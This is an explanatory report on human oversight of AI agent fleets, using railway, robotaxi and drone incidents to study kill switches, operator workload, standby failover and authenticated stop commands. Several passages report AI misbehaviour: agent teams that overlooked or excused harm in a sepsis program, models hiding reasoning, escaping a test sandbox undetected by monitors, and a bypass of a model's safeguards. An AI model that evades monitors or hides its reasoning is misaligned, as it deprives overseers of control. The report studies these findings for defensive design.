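The bill excludes incidents during structured testing. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) notes that this exclusion matters for the July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face, which OpenAI disclosed two days before the bill was introduced. The intrusion began during a test, with a model that OpenAI hadn't released. A lawyer could argue that the exclusion stopped applying once the agents reached the open internet, but a model that nobody outside the company had paid for would probably not meet the bill's revenue requirement.

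Ted Lieu, the Democratic congressman who introduced the bill with the Republican Nathaniel Moran, wants Congress to pass it before the session ends. The bill was still in committee in late November 2026. Lieu's election as chair of the House Democrats may help its chances in the next Congress.

### California and its driverless fleets

In 2024 California's legislature passed S.B. 1047, which would have required developers of the largest models to be able to shut them down fully, but the governor vetoed it. A later state law, S.B. 53, requires developers to report critical safety incidents but gives the officials who receive the reports no power to stop a model. On 18 September 2026 the governor issued an executive order meant to advance the creation of an AI kill switch. Feldgoise and colleagues list the order among recent proposals to require one.

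The state already has much stronger powers over robotaxis. In October 2023 its Department of Motor Vehicles suspended the driverless permits of the robotaxi company Cruise after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian. Because a company needs a permit to operate, the state can stop its whole driverless fleet without access to any of the cars. No comparable permit exists for a fleet of software agents that maintains servers.

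California also has a faster and narrower tool. Under Assembly Bill 1777, passed in 2024, emergency officials can send a robotaxi company a message marking out an area, and the company must direct its cars to leave or avoid it within two minutes. Officials choose the area because they know where the emergency is, and the company decides how to move its cars. Such a message could keep more cars from driving into a blocked street, but it would help less with cars that had already stalled there, as many did in the San Francisco power cut.

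### The June 2026 directive

In June 2026 the US government stopped two AI models without using any law written for the purpose. Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5 to the public on 9 June. It was the same model as Claude Mythos 5, which the company gave only to a small group of cyber-defenders and infrastructure providers. Classifiers in the public version sent requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry to a weaker model.

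On 12 June the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend access to both models for all foreign nationals, including its own employees. Anthropic couldn't separate its users by nationality, so it withdrew the models from everyone. According to an Axios headline that Perez cites, it had 90 minutes to do so.

The government cited its national-security authority and a demonstrated way to bypass the safeguards. If the bypass gave foreign attackers the full abilities of a model that the company considered too dangerous for general release, waiting until someone used the bypass could have led to serious harm. On this view, suspicion was enough to justify a stop, as it is on a railway.

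Anthropic replied that the bypass was narrow and already known, that other public models had comparable abilities, and that nobody had shown any harm. If other models did have comparable abilities, the stop achieved little, because attackers could have used one of those instead. The company accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments, but wanted a legal process that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

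It is hard to judge who was right because the government never published the directive or disclosed a specific national-security finding. Most of what is known about the order therefore comes from the company it targeted. The government may have had a good reason, but outsiders can't check it. An emergency order could reasonably begin with little explanation if the government had to give its reasons to a court or an independent reviewer within days.

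The stop was also much broader than the order, because Anthropic had no way to make it narrower. A company that can restrict its service by country, customer or type of request is less likely to have to withdraw it from everyone.

The return went better. The government validated a classifier that Anthropic had trained to block the demonstrated bypass. It loosened its restrictions on Mythos in late June, and Fable returned worldwide on 1 July, 19 days after the order. Tying the return to a tested fix was sensible, though blocking one bypass is only weak evidence that there are no others.

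In 2010 an American federal judge blocked the government's moratorium on deepwater drilling, partly because the government had assumed that every rig was as dangerous as the one that had exploded. The government replaced the moratorium with another to the same effect. The judge's objection would be weaker against an order to stop every copy of a single AI model, because the copies are likely to share the same flaw.

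The AI Kill Switch Act would probably not have authorised the June directive. The bill doesn't cover misuse, such as a user getting past a model's safeguards, unless the model also does something its developer didn't intend and the results are serious enough. Even if the bill passes, a government that wants to act on a newly discovered bypass may turn to export controls again.

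## How many agents one person can oversee

An overseer with the authority to stop or release agents also needs time to use it. Researchers who study how people control robots call the number that one person can manage the fan-out. Olsen and Wood, in *Fan-out*, a paper from 2004, estimate it with a simple formula:

fan-out = activity time / interaction time

Activity time is how long a robot keeps making progress after an instruction, and interaction time is how long the person spends on the robot each time. A car needs its driver's attention whenever it is moving, so one person can drive only one at a time. A factory robot that takes a day to set up may then run for months, so one person can look after many.

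### Robots in a maze

Olsen and Wood tested the formula with simulated robots that searched mazes for hidden targets. (Some of the first volunteers took their pay without really trying, so the researchers switched to races with cash prizes.) In one race, eight people each had 18 robots and ten targets to find. The robots differed in how they dealt with obstacles:

| Robot | Activity time | Robots active at once | Effort per interaction |
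|---|---|---|---|
| Stops at an obstacle | 4.36 | 1.46 | 3.06 |
| Bounces off it | 7.82 | 2.94 | 2.77 |
| Plans a way round it | 14.42 | 5.11 | 2.88 |

The researchers couldn't measure interaction time directly, because much of it is thinking, so they calculated a measure of effort from the other two quantities. All three robots had the same controls, and the effort was about the same for each, as the formula predicts. On a smaller display that forced people to scroll, the effort rose by 25% to 46%.

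The formula works less well when the number of active robots changes a lot. When the researchers made the bouncing robots five times as fast, the number active fell from 4.4 to 1.6, but the effort per interaction also fell by 28%, probably because someone with fewer robots running spends less time checking on them and remembering what each was doing. Interactions should take more effort in a large fleet, so a fan-out calculated for 200 agents from interaction times measured on a few will probably be too high.

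### Waiting for attention

The formula also leaves out waiting. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, add it:

fan-out = neglect time / (interaction time + waiting time) + 1

Neglect time is how long a vehicle performs acceptably without attention. After that it may have to wait because the operator is busy with another vehicle or hasn't noticed the problem.

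In one experiment, 12 people, most with military or flying experience, each supervised four simulated drones on an attack mission. The drones waited mostly because their supervisor hadn't noticed a problem. These waits averaged 264 seconds, compared with 35 seconds in the queue for the supervisor's attention. Including both kinds of wait cut the predicted fan-out, the number of drones one person can oversee, by 36% to 67%, depending on how much the software helped.

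The 36% cut came from the most automated version, in which the drones armed and fired unless the operator objected within 30 seconds. Only three people tried each version, so the percentages are rough. Still, the result suggests that automation can shorten each interaction without ensuring that the operator notices when something goes wrong.

### A queue for 200 agents

Waiting grows with the number of vehicles, so a figure measured with four drones is of little use for a fleet of 200 agents. A queueing model can give a better estimate.

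Suppose each of the 200 agents in the server fleet needs a decision from the overseer once every two hours, so she gets 100 requests an hour. She spends 30 seconds on each, so she can handle 120 an hour. Olsen and Wood's formula gives a fan-out of 240 (two hours divided by 30 seconds), which suggests she has room for 40 more agents.

In practice she doesn't, because requests arrive unevenly and she can't save the time from a quiet spell for a busy one. If λ requests arrive each hour and she can handle μ, the mean delay between a request and her decision, in hours, is

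1 / (μ − λ)

| Requests an hour | Share of time she is busy | Mean delay |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 50% | 1 minute |
| 84 | 70% | 1.7 minutes |
| 100 | 83% | 3 minutes |
| 115 | 96% | 12 minutes |
| 119 | 99% | 60 minutes |

Adding 30 agents would raise the load from 100 to 115 requests an hour and quadruple the mean delay. At 120 an hour, the average backlog would keep growing. Cummings and Mitchell cite several studies in which operators did significantly worse when they were busy more than 70% of the time. A 70% limit would restrict the operator to 84 requests an hour, or 168 agents.

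In the model, requests arrive independently at a steady average rate. Most take less than 30 seconds to handle, but a few take much longer (handling times follow an exponential distribution). She takes requests in order and never has a break.

The most dangerous assumption is that requests arrive independently, because a single fault can set off many alarms. Suppose a network failure adds 40 alarms at once to the usual 100 requests an hour. The alarms take 20 minutes to handle, so a request that arrives just after them waits more than 20 minutes. The supervisor has time for only 20 requests an hour beyond the usual 100, so the backlog takes about two hours to clear. If the usual rate were 115 an hour, it would take eight hours. The San Francisco power cut caused a similar burst when Waymo's cars sent repeated requests for help at junctions where the traffic lights were out.

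Thirty seconds is also optimistic. It may be enough to read a message, but not to restore files from a backup. If one request in 20 needs a five-minute check, the average rises to about 44 seconds and her capacity falls to 83 requests an hour. With 100 an hour arriving, she could keep up only by checking less, so even a conscientious overseer could start approving requests out of habit.

### How many robotaxis each person handles

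Robotaxi companies employ remote staff to help cars in situations the software may not handle correctly. Waymo has about 70 on duty worldwide at any time for some 3,000 cars, according to Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026). That is about 43 cars per person. Waymo declined to give such a ratio at its San Francisco hearing, but supplied these figures when Senator Edward J. Markey's office questioned seven companies for an investigation.

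Waymo says its remote staff respond to requests from its cars and suggest actions, but the car's software controls the driving, including steering and braking. Confirming that a car may cross a junction where the traffic lights are out is a much weaker power than a proceed override, because the car can still stop for a pedestrian.

The ratio alone doesn't show whether the staff are overloaded. If each of 43 cars asked a question about once every half hour, and each question took 30 seconds, one person would be busy about 70% of the time. None of the seven companies disclosed how often their staff intervene, so outsiders can't do this calculation with real figures. Axios also reports that staff qualifications and response times varied significantly between companies.

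Waymo's figures are from March 2026 and may be out of date. Its fleet had grown to 4,000 cars by October, and Hubbard (2026) reports in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* that September was its busiest month yet in California, with about 51,000 rides a day. At the March ratio, the 20,000 cars planned for the end of 2027 would need about 470 people on duty. To hire fewer, Waymo would need cars that ask for help less often or staff who answer faster.

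### Too little to do

An overseer can also have too little work. Pachl observes that recent German accidents caused by signallers' mistakes almost always happened at small posts where the normal work is rather boring. In his view, people's thoughts drift when they have little to do, and they are more likely to make a mistake when they have to concentrate again. He considers a ban on phones almost impossible to enforce and thinks giving signallers enough work is more effective. He therefore supports moving them into control centres with 6 to 20 workstations.

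This is plausible, but Pachl gives no accident rates for quiet and busy posts. Small posts may also have poorer equipment, like the incomplete panel at Bad Aibling, so boredom may not be the only cause. A busy post is not necessarily safer either, as the collision at Battersea Park showed.

The drone experiment offers some support, since operators of the most automated version had less to do but still missed some problems. However, the operators knew they were being tested, and each 30-minute session included at least seven events that required a new plan. An engineer watching a reliable fleet through an uneventful night has far less to keep her alert, so the experiment may understate the problem.

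A fleet can both underload and overload the engineer in one shift. She might have nothing to do for five hours and then get 40 alarms at once. Her average workload for the night would look comfortable, which would hide both problems.

### Agents that leave problems to each other

The calculations so far assume that agents ask for help when they need it. But Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) found in *Aligning AI Teams* that agents in a team may not even look for a problem that one agent working alone would find and fix.

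Researchers gave the same job either to a single agent or to a team of nine, one of which managed the other eight. One job was to write a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient. No program could do both on the test data, so the agents had to choose between safety and cost. The researchers ran this test about 30 times for each set-up on each of five Anthropic models.

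With Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models, the teams' programs had a sepsis detection rate 59 percentage points lower than the single agents' programs. The gap was about 35 points for two other models and five points or less for the remaining two. On a second job, a news recommender that was supposed to avoid misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, three points. An operator therefore can't predict how a team will behave from tests of single agents, or even from tests of the same team on another job.

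Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility, in which each member of a group leaves a problem to the others. On average, only about 27% of the ordinary teams' runs included an agent that saw the finished sepsis program miss patients, partly because agents often tested only their own part. Team agents that did see the harm were more likely than single agents to ignore it, excuse it or leave it to someone else. Differences in testing, noticing and attempting a fix accounted statistically for 84% of the sepsis gap, but only 16% of the gap on the news job.

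The researchers then changed how the teams worked. The table shows the average gain in safety score over an ordinary team, in percentage points:

| Set-up | Sepsis | News |
|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 24.1 | 12.4 |
| Team with a group chat | 12.5 | 4.3 |
| Team with a safety lead | 26.4 | 1.5 |
| Team with a safety document | 15.2 | 5.3 |
| Team with both a lead and a document | 31.8 | 8.5 |

The safety lead was an agent responsible for the whole program's safety, and it could change any file. A group chat lets an agent report a problem but doesn't settle who should fix it. That may be why the lead did better than the chat on the sepsis job. The chat helped Mythos Preview a lot there but made almost no difference to two other models. On the news job, the lead alone achieved almost nothing. Only combining a lead with a document setting out the safety requirements worked fairly reliably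 on both jobs, while having agents review each other's work did not.

This evidence is limited to five models from one company. The researchers also used one of them, Claude Sonnet 4.6, to judge from the transcripts whether agents had tested the program or noticed harm, and its input included each run's outcome. The researchers assigned the set-ups at random, so the gains are good evidence that the set-ups matter, but the explanation for the gains is less certain.

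The study means that a short queue isn't necessarily a good sign for the engineer. If every agent assumes that another is checking the backups, she will get no requests about them. She could make one agent responsible for restoring a sample of files every hour and authorize it to pause deletions if the restore fails. The agent shouldn't be able to release anything, so it would have less power than the leads in the experiment.

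### When the visible reasoning is incomplete

Many models write out their reasoning before they act, which can help an overseer decide quickly. If agent 64 writes that it plans to restart a server because the database has hung, the overseer knows what to check. This saves time only if the written reasoning includes the reasons that matter.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models before their release. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, its technical report on these tests, conclude that many of the properties that make models possible to monitor are weakening, some faster than the institute expected. A summary of the findings by a Chinese technology news site, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), gives some of the figures:

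- OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved maths problems without writing out any working that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The limit for earlier models was about six minutes.
- Recent models were better at leaving specified content out of their written reasoning when told to, though they struggled to keep this up over tens of thousands of words.
- When told to break out of the weakest simulated sandbox, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 succeeded without alerting the monitor in 45% of the runs in which it tried. Earlier models managed less than 15%.

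In the last test, the model refused to try in 64% of all runs and escaped unnoticed in about 16%. AISI tested a pre-release version with its safeguards off, and the monitor saw only the model's actions, not its reasoning. The tests show what models can do when instructed, not how often they hide things in ordinary use.

An agent's visible reasoning can still give an overseer good reason to stop it, for example if it writes that it plans to delete the backups. But harmless-looking reasoning is a poor reason to release a blocked action, because the agent may have left something out or done part of the thinking without writing it down.

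Checking the action itself takes longer. If it raises her average time per request from 30 to 45 seconds, her capacity falls from 120 requests an hour to 80, which is too few for the 200-agent fleet. One person might therefore be able to oversee fewer agents if their models are harder to monitor, even if the agents make no more mistakes.

Monitors also caught nearly all the escapes that required the most complicated actions. This suggests that strong sandboxes block many attempts and make the rest easier to notice.

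### Making the workload manageable

The best-supported remedy is to send the overseer fewer requests. In the drone experiment, the same people supervised one session with seven events that required a new plan and another with 13. Queues and unnoticed problems were both significantly worse in the busier session. In the queueing model, fixing the causes of 15 false alarms an hour would cut the mean delay from 12 minutes to three.

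If the company can't reduce the requests, it can add a second overseer. With two people sharing one queue of 100 requests an hour, the mean delay falls from three minutes to about 36 seconds, and a burst of 40 alarms clears in about 17 minutes instead of two hours. This is expensive, and on quiet nights it leaves two people with too little to do. Companies with several fleets could have their overseers share a queue, much as the control centres Pachl describes bring together signallers from several quiet posts.

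Grouping related alarms helps most during a burst. If the screen shows the 40 alarms as one network fault that takes five minutes to handle, the backlog clears in about half an hour. The argument for grouping is based on arithmetic and on incidents such as Holland Park, where several alarms had the same cause. But a group may hide an unrelated fault, such as one agent deleting backups while 39 others report the network failure. A program should therefore confirm that alarms share a cause before grouping them, even if they arrive together.

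Automated triage puts urgent requests first. If 10% of the 100 requests an hour are urgent, their mean delay falls from three minutes to just under one, while the others wait about 14 seconds longer on average. Even at 115 requests an hour, the urgent ones wait only about a minute. But an urgent request that the program misclassifies waits with the rest, whose mean delay at that load is about 13 minutes.

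One way to set priorities comes from power grid control. *Human-AI interaction in safety-critical network infrastructures* (Mussi, Metelli and colleagues, 2025) describes a "last time to decide", the deadline minus the time the action takes. If a disk will be full at 03:30 and clearing it takes ten minutes, the engineer has to decide by 03:20. The program could sort requests by this time and stop non-urgent work if she is about to miss it.

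Advice about where to look can also backfire. One version of the drone software highlighted periods when the operator would probably be busy and suggested changes to the schedule. Operators became so absorbed in improving the schedule that they lost track of the drones, and long queues built up late in the busier sessions. A triage screen should therefore suggest what to do next without giving the overseer a plan to keep improving.

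Drills have the weakest direct evidence. After Bad Aibling, the German investigators recommended more training on simulators, including on the effects of boredom and distraction. More practice might have helped the signaller there, who chose the wrong emergency call. But neither the recommendation nor Pachl's discussion of it includes a trial showing that drills reduce errors.

The server company could measure the effect on its own staff. It could send the engineer a realistic fault without warning, on servers that hold no customer data, and record how long she takes to notice it and decide what to do. Some drills should come late in a quiet night, and others should include 40 alarms. The company could then use her measured times, instead of the assumed 30 seconds, to decide how many agents to give her.

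## When the coordinator or the command channel fails

An overseer depends on computers to show her the fleet and carry her commands, however much time she has. She will usually notice if the computers crash. A failure that leaves her screen looking normal is more dangerous, and this happened to signallers in Wales in 2017.

### Four trains without their speed limits

The Cambrian lines in Wales have no signals beside the track. A control centre at Machynlleth sends each train its movement authority and speed limits by radio. RAIB's *Loss of safety critical signalling data on the Cambrian Coast line* (2019) describes how seven temporary speed limits disappeared from the system overnight. All seven were near level crossings, where people need enough time to see a train coming.

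Just after 11 p.m. on 19 October 2017, a train requested a piece of track that it had already given up. The radio block centre, the computer that issues movement authorities, restarted in response, as designed. This happened 10 to 12 times a year. Trains got no new authorities during the restart, so the failure was safe up to this point.

The restart also wiped the temporary limits from the computer's memory. A separate server, which the signallers used to enter the limits, should have sent them again but didn't. Its screen still marked all seven with green flags, meaning they were in force. The signallers had to compare the screen with a printed list before reopening the line. The two matched, so they reopened it.

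Drivers were supposed to know the limits from weekly notices, but the drivers of the first three trains the next morning reported nothing. At about 10:02 a fourth train went through a 30 km/h limit at about 80 km/h, without an accident. Its driver reported a fault with his display only after that, and a technician then discovered that no train was receiving the limits.

### Why the screen stayed green

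The server ran several small programs, called threads, side by side. One exchanged data with the screen and another with the radio block centre. A third had stopped. It was meant to pass the limits between the other two and check that the radio block centre held what the signallers had entered.

The two outer threads tested their own links every half-second and would have raised an alarm if a link had failed. Both links were working, but nothing tested the middle thread. It sent only changes to the screen, so when it stopped, the screen kept showing the picture from before the restart. The button for reopening the line also became active, although it should have worked only if the limits matched.

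The thread probably stopped because of a corrupted database. The server stored each limit in two formats under one name, and in laboratory tests the thread stopped when it couldn't match the two. RAIB couldn't be certain of the cause, because staff had erased some of the evidence while restoring the service. With the thread stopped, the system could have looked normal indefinitely, as long as nobody changed a limit and the radio block centre didn't restart.

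There were two clues that night, but nobody had told the signallers to watch for either. An error message would have appeared briefly in an equipment room where nobody normally works. The flags would also have returned all at once, whereas after a normal restart they turn green one by one.

A fleet's control screen can mislead an engineer in the same way. Suppose a coordinator restarts and loses seven temporary instructions, such as "leave server 12 alone until Friday", while the screen still lists them. To prevent this, the screen should receive updates even when nothing has changed, each with a time and a running number, and it should go blank when the updates stop. The engineer should also test the instructions. On the Cambrian line, staff re-entered the limits by hand and sent out a test train to confirm that the limits reached the cab. Similarly, for each instruction, the engineer can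 send the gate a request that the instruction should block.

### What the safety case missed

The Cambrian designers built the radio block centre to Safety Integrity Level 4, the strictest level, but they built the server that supplied temporary speed limits only to Level 2. Ansaldo STS, the supplier, relied on signallers checking the screen to compensate for the server's lower level.

That could work only if the screen got its information by a different route from the one used to load the limits. But both relied on the middle thread, so one fault removed the limits and hid their removal. The software requirements, written by engineers in France, never specified that the routes had to be separate. A team in Spain wrote the software, and RAIB thinks that team probably didn't know the separation mattered.

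The safety case also relied on work for a French high-speed line that was still under development. The French project later changed its radio block centre to keep temporary limits after a restart, so that track maintenance staff would not have to check them each time. This change accidentally removed the weakness, but the Welsh system kept the old design. An independent assessor had asked for evidence that someone had assessed the French version, but then accepted a review that predated the change.

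Temporary speed limits normally last no more than six months, but the one that the fourth train broke had been in place since 2014. If it had been made permanent, the radio block centre would have kept it in memory that survives a restart. A fleet may also accumulate temporary instructions that stay in force for months, and these should go into the gate's permanent configuration.

RAIB made five recommendations. It asked Network Rail, which owns the line, to write a procedure for buying safety-critical software, to share lessons from software failures more widely and to preserve the data that investigators need. It asked Hitachi, which had taken over the supplier, to review its design process and to find a technical fix that did not depend on signallers checking reloaded limits. In the meantime, staff began to follow each automatic restart with a second one and to check the limits on a separate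 data logger, which provided an independent check.

*Loss of safety critical signalling data on the Cambrian Coast line* (Stewart, 2023), a letter from the rail regulator, closed the first recommendation after the industry published a new standard. The letter also includes a reply from HS1, the high-speed line to the Channel Tunnel. On HS1, the interlocking stores temporary limits, and the signaller's display reloads them from the interlocking after a restart. Staff can also set some limits with a physical switch and padlock it. This arrangement is better for a fleet too, so the gate should store the restrictions and the screen should read them from the gate.

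Simon French, RAIB's chief inspector at the time, drew a more general lesson: "Digital railways need to detect when they have failed." A Level 4 computer can accurately transmit an empty list, so using one doesn't remove the need for that detection.

### The standby computer at Tsuen Wan

If a coordinator or gate fails, a standby can take over, but it needs to have the right information. EMSD's *Investigation Report on Incident of the New Signalling System Testing* (2019) describes a standby in Hong Kong that didn't. (EMSD is the Electrical and Mechanical Services Department, which regulates railway safety there.)

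At 2:44 a.m. on 18 March 2019, the railway company MTR was testing a new signalling system on its Tsuen Wan line with no passengers on board. The drill used 34 trains to practise having a third control computer take over after the first two failed. A train entering Central station at 19 km/h hit another that was leaving over the same crossover at 31 km/h. The driver of the entering train had pressed his emergency stop button, but too late. Both drivers went to hospital and left the same day.

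The second computer kept a full copy of the first one's data. The designers had the third keep only a partial copy, so that bad data that had disabled the first two would not disable it as well. They left out six kinds of data, including the conflict zones, which are stretches of track that only one train may occupy at a time. The third computer was supposed to rebuild these from its own database and from equipment along the line.

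Because of a programming error, the third computer never ran the routine that set up the conflict zone at Central, so it allowed both trains onto the crossover. MTR told the Hong Kong Legislative Council that the error dated from July 2017, when the contractor changed the software because it had found that the program didn't follow the original design.

The contractor's documents listed some of the data that the third computer wouldn't receive, but not the conflict zones, so later checks had nothing to compare the software with. Nobody had fully simulated this switchover with conflicting routes before trying it with real trains. An independent safety assessor had been warning since October 2018 about weaknesses in how the contractor developed the software. MTR postponed the opening by six months but continued the drills. EMSD's experts note that nobody had clearly advised MTR to suspend the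 drills, and that a further software audit might not have found the error.

MTR had asked for the third computer so that trains could keep running when the other two failed. One of EMSD's consultants found that nobody had demonstrated a need for it. EMSD criticised the contractor for not fully assessing the risks of this unusual design, and said MTR should not rely too much on its contractor.

A standby gate could make the same mistake. Suppose the main gate fails at 02:00:30, when agent 17 has a lease on the customer database until 02:05:00. If the standby starts with an empty list of leases, it will find no conflict and may let agent 142 into the same database. The standby therefore has to treat a missing list differently from an empty one.

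As with a change of rules, the simplest safe approach is for the standby to grant nothing until the longest possible lease has run out. It must then confirm with each database that no commands are still running. The main gate may also come back and start granting leases, so each takeover should get a higher number than the last, and the databases should reject commands approved under a lower number. Engineers should first test all this on dummy servers with conflicting requests.

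### When two channels fail together

The designers at Tsuen Wan were right to worry about a common-cause failure, in which one fault disables several protections at once. Suppose a fleet has two ways to stop its agents, and each fails once in 1,000 attempts. If the failures are independent, both fail together once in a million attempts.

Now suppose that a share β of each channel's failures comes from causes that disable both. If p is the chance that one channel fails, the chance that both fail is approximately

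βp + ((1 − β)p)²

With p at one in 1,000, this gives:

| Share of failures in common | Both channels fail |
|---|---|
| None | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 1% | 1 in 91,000 |
| 10% | 1 in 9,900 |
| 50% | 1 in 2,000 |

If even a tenth of the failures are shared, the pair of channels is about 100 times as likely to fail as it would be if the channels failed independently. Adding a third channel with the same shared weakness reduces the chance of total failure only from one in 9,900 to one in 10,000. Cutting the shared portion from 10% to 1% reduces the pair's chance of failure by a factor of about nine.

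The shared portion is hard to measure. To be 95% confident that joint failures are rarer than one in 10,000, engineers would need about 30,000 tests without a joint failure. They could run a test every minute for three weeks, but identical tests would probably miss the unusual conditions that cause joint failures.

Control centres that are far apart can still fail together if they share a flaw. On 17 March 2022, 19 railway control centres across Poland stopped working at once. Zubrzycka-Wasil's *Crisis Management System on Rail Networks in Poland* reports that the railways cancelled 457 trains and delayed 1,328. The manufacturer, Alstom, blamed an error in how its equipment handled the time, though sabotage was an obvious suspicion because the invasion of Ukraine had begun three weeks earlier.

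At Tsuen Wan, too, the separation was only partial. Tang (2019) points out in *18 March 2019 TWL MTR crash report* that the three computers had the same hardware and common software. Keeping some data separate protected the standby from bad data, but a bug in the common software could still affect it.

### What a coordinator, a gate and a monitor may share

A company may think of its coordinator, permission gate and monitor as three protections, but they can fail together if they depend on the same things:

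| Shared dependency | How they could fail together | How to separate them |
|---|---|---|
| AI model | One misleading text fools the coordinator and the monitor | Keep the gate's rules outside any model; run the monitor on a different one |
| Cloud account | A suspended account or a stolen administrator key disables the gate and the stop button | Put the gate and the stop button in an account with different administrators |
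| Software update | One bad update breaks everything on the same night | Update the gate and the fleet on different days |
| Records | The monitor checks the coordinator's work against the coordinator's own list | Have the monitor read the servers directly |
| Clock | If the clock stops, no lease ever expires | Compare two clocks and refuse new leases if they disagree |

The shared model is probably the hardest to deal with. A second model from another company is worth using, but the two error rates can't be multiplied as if they were independent.

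Separation also has drawbacks. A second account needs its own keys and administrators, and a gate that gets updates a week late keeps known flaws a week longer. The company should start with the gate and the stop button, because the engineer will need them when everything else has failed.

If the monitor's model becomes unavailable while the agents' model still works, the agents could work unmonitored for hours. The gate should therefore stop granting leases when it has received nothing from the monitor for about a minute.

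### Forged stops in Poland

An attacker can deliberately make several protections fail at once, so figures for accidental failures are a poor guide to attacks. An attacker may also use the protections themselves. In late August 2023, unauthorised people repeatedly sent the "radio-stop", an emergency signal that halts Polish trains remotely.

More than 20 trains stopped near Szczecin at about 11:30 p.m., and traffic resumed at around 2 a.m., according to CFTS's *Unauthorized interference in railway operations causing train stoppages increases in Poland*. Brussels Signal's *Polish rail traffic disrupted by rogue radio signal with Russian national anthem* (2023) reports that the attackers also broadcast the Russian national anthem and part of a speech by Vladimir Putin. Incidents that weekend stopped or delayed nearly 100 trains in at least four regions (the total is from Radio Poland's *False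 emergency signals stop trains across Poland* (2023)). On 29 August, false signals stopped another 25 trains, according to Reuters' *Poland investigates further cases of railway disruptions* (2023).

A Polish security official linked the attacks to Russian efforts to destabilise the country, whose railways carry supplies to Ukraine. The police arrested two men in Białystok, one of them a serving police officer. Neither the official's claim nor the arrests establish who was behind all the incidents. Security Affairs' *Poland’s authorities investigate a hacking attack on country’s railways* notes that the signal was easy to forge, so almost anyone could have copied the first attack.

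Trains could not distinguish a genuine stop signal from a false one. Poland already planned to move its railways to a digital radio system that can authenticate users, but until then the railway had to accept false stops or give up a signal that might prevent a collision. Brussels Signal reported that nobody was in danger near Szczecin, so this was the safer way for the signal to fail.

### The brake command on American freight trains

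American freight trains have a similar weakness with a potentially worse outcome. A device on the last wagon reports to the locomotive by radio and can apply the brakes at the rear. In July 2025 CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, disclosed that the device doesn't properly check where a command comes from. The message includes a checksum, a number that reveals accidental errors but doesn't prove who sent the message.

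CISA warned that an attacker could use a forged command to stop a train suddenly or cause its brakes to fail (quoted in Luczak, *CISA Issues EoT, HoT Device Advisory*). A researcher first reported the weakness in 2012, 13 years before SecurityWeek and others covered the disclosure.

The flaw is in the shared radio standard, so one manufacturer can't repair it alone. Siemens, which makes some of the devices, said it planned no software fix. The Association of American Railroads is working on replacements for both the equipment and the standard. A fleet operator can avoid such a long wait by building authentication into the command format before thousands of agents depend on it.

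### Triton

In 2017 attackers installed malware, later named Triton, on safety controllers at a petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia. These controllers are separate from the computers that run the plant, and they shut it down if, for example, the pressure gets too high. An attacker who takes control of them can shut the plant down needlessly or, much worse, stop them from shutting it down in an emergency.

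The attack was discovered because some controllers detected an inconsistency and shut the plant down. The attackers had reached the controllers through the plant's network. A physical key on each controller can block changes to its program, but staff had left the keys in the position that allows changes. The remedies were to lock the keys in the safe position, raise an alarm if anyone turns one, and separate the safety network from the rest of the plant.

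The permission gate is the fleet's safety controller. Its rules should be read-only while agents are running, and changing them should require something that no program can do, such as turning a key or plugging in a device.

Authentication does not protect against someone with legitimate access. Zubrzycka-Wasil describes a Polish dispute in which newly serviced trains would not start. Hackers hired by the maintenance company found software that could immobilise a train after it had spent more than ten days at a competitor's workshop. They suspected the manufacturer, which denied wrongdoing. If a supplier hid similar code in an agent's software, it would carry the supplier's genuine signature, so a fleet operator needs to inspect updates as well as verify who sent them.

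### An open stop or a guarded one

Anyone can use an open stop, including an attacker. A guarded stop keeps attackers out, but it may reject a genuine command because someone has lost a key or a certificate has expired. Perez argues that designers have to weigh the risks of stopping too little and stopping too much together.

Suppose a fleet needs two emergency stops a year, and strict authentication wrongly rejects 1% of them. If a missed stop does 1,000 times as much harm as a needless one, the authentication costs the equivalent of

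2 × 0.01 × 1,000 = 20

needless stops a year. It is worth having only if it prevents more than 20 forged stops. If a simpler check rejects just 0.1% of genuine stops, it pays for itself after two.

For releases, the balance is reversed. If strict authentication wrongly rejects ten genuine releases a year, the cost is ten delays. If it prevents one forged release that would have caused an accident, it saves the equivalent of 1,000. These numbers are invented, but they show why the two commands need different protection:

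| | Stop | Release |
|---|---|---|
| Proof of identity | An ordinary login, or a wired button in the control room | A hardware key held by a named approver |
| What the command must name | The agents or resources to stop | The exact action, resource and expiry time |
| Protection against a copied command | Useful but not essential | A number that the gate accepts only once |
| If the proof is missing or wrong | A short, narrow pause while someone investigates | Refusal |
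| If the gate can't check the proof | Stop anyway | Refusal |

The last row matters most in a crisis, because the fault that makes a stop necessary may also have disabled the login service. A button wired directly to the gate doesn't depend on that service, and a remote attacker can't press it.

Light authentication is enough for a command that only makes the gate refuse new leases. A stop that can itself do damage, such as the American brake command or halting a database halfway through a migration, needs stronger authentication. Lifting a stop should require authentication as strong as that for a release, because otherwise an attacker could undo the engineer's stop.

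### Do cheap stops invite disruption?

Someone who can easily stop a fleet may do it repeatedly. In Poland a few radio signals delayed nearly 100 trains, and in wartime even a few hours' delay can matter. An attacker could also stop the agents that install security updates and then exploit the flaws those updates would have fixed. And if most stops are false, engineers may learn to release them without checking, as signallers did with the locks at St Johns.

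This is a good reason to give an unverified stop no more effect than an agent's alarm, which pauses new work on one database for two minutes. If the server fleet manages 50 databases, someone who keeps sending false stops can block new work on one indefinitely, but the other 49 are unaffected. To prevent an attacker from pausing all 50 at once, the gate could allow unverified stops on at most five databases at a time and call the engineer when they reach that limit.

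The limit delays a full stop in a real emergency. If every database is in danger and the engineer takes 30 seconds to order a full stop, agents working on the other 45 will perform about 2,700 actions in that time. That delay is acceptable if forged stops are common and real emergencies on that scale are rare. A company that has never seen a forged stop could begin with a higher limit and lower it if attacks start.

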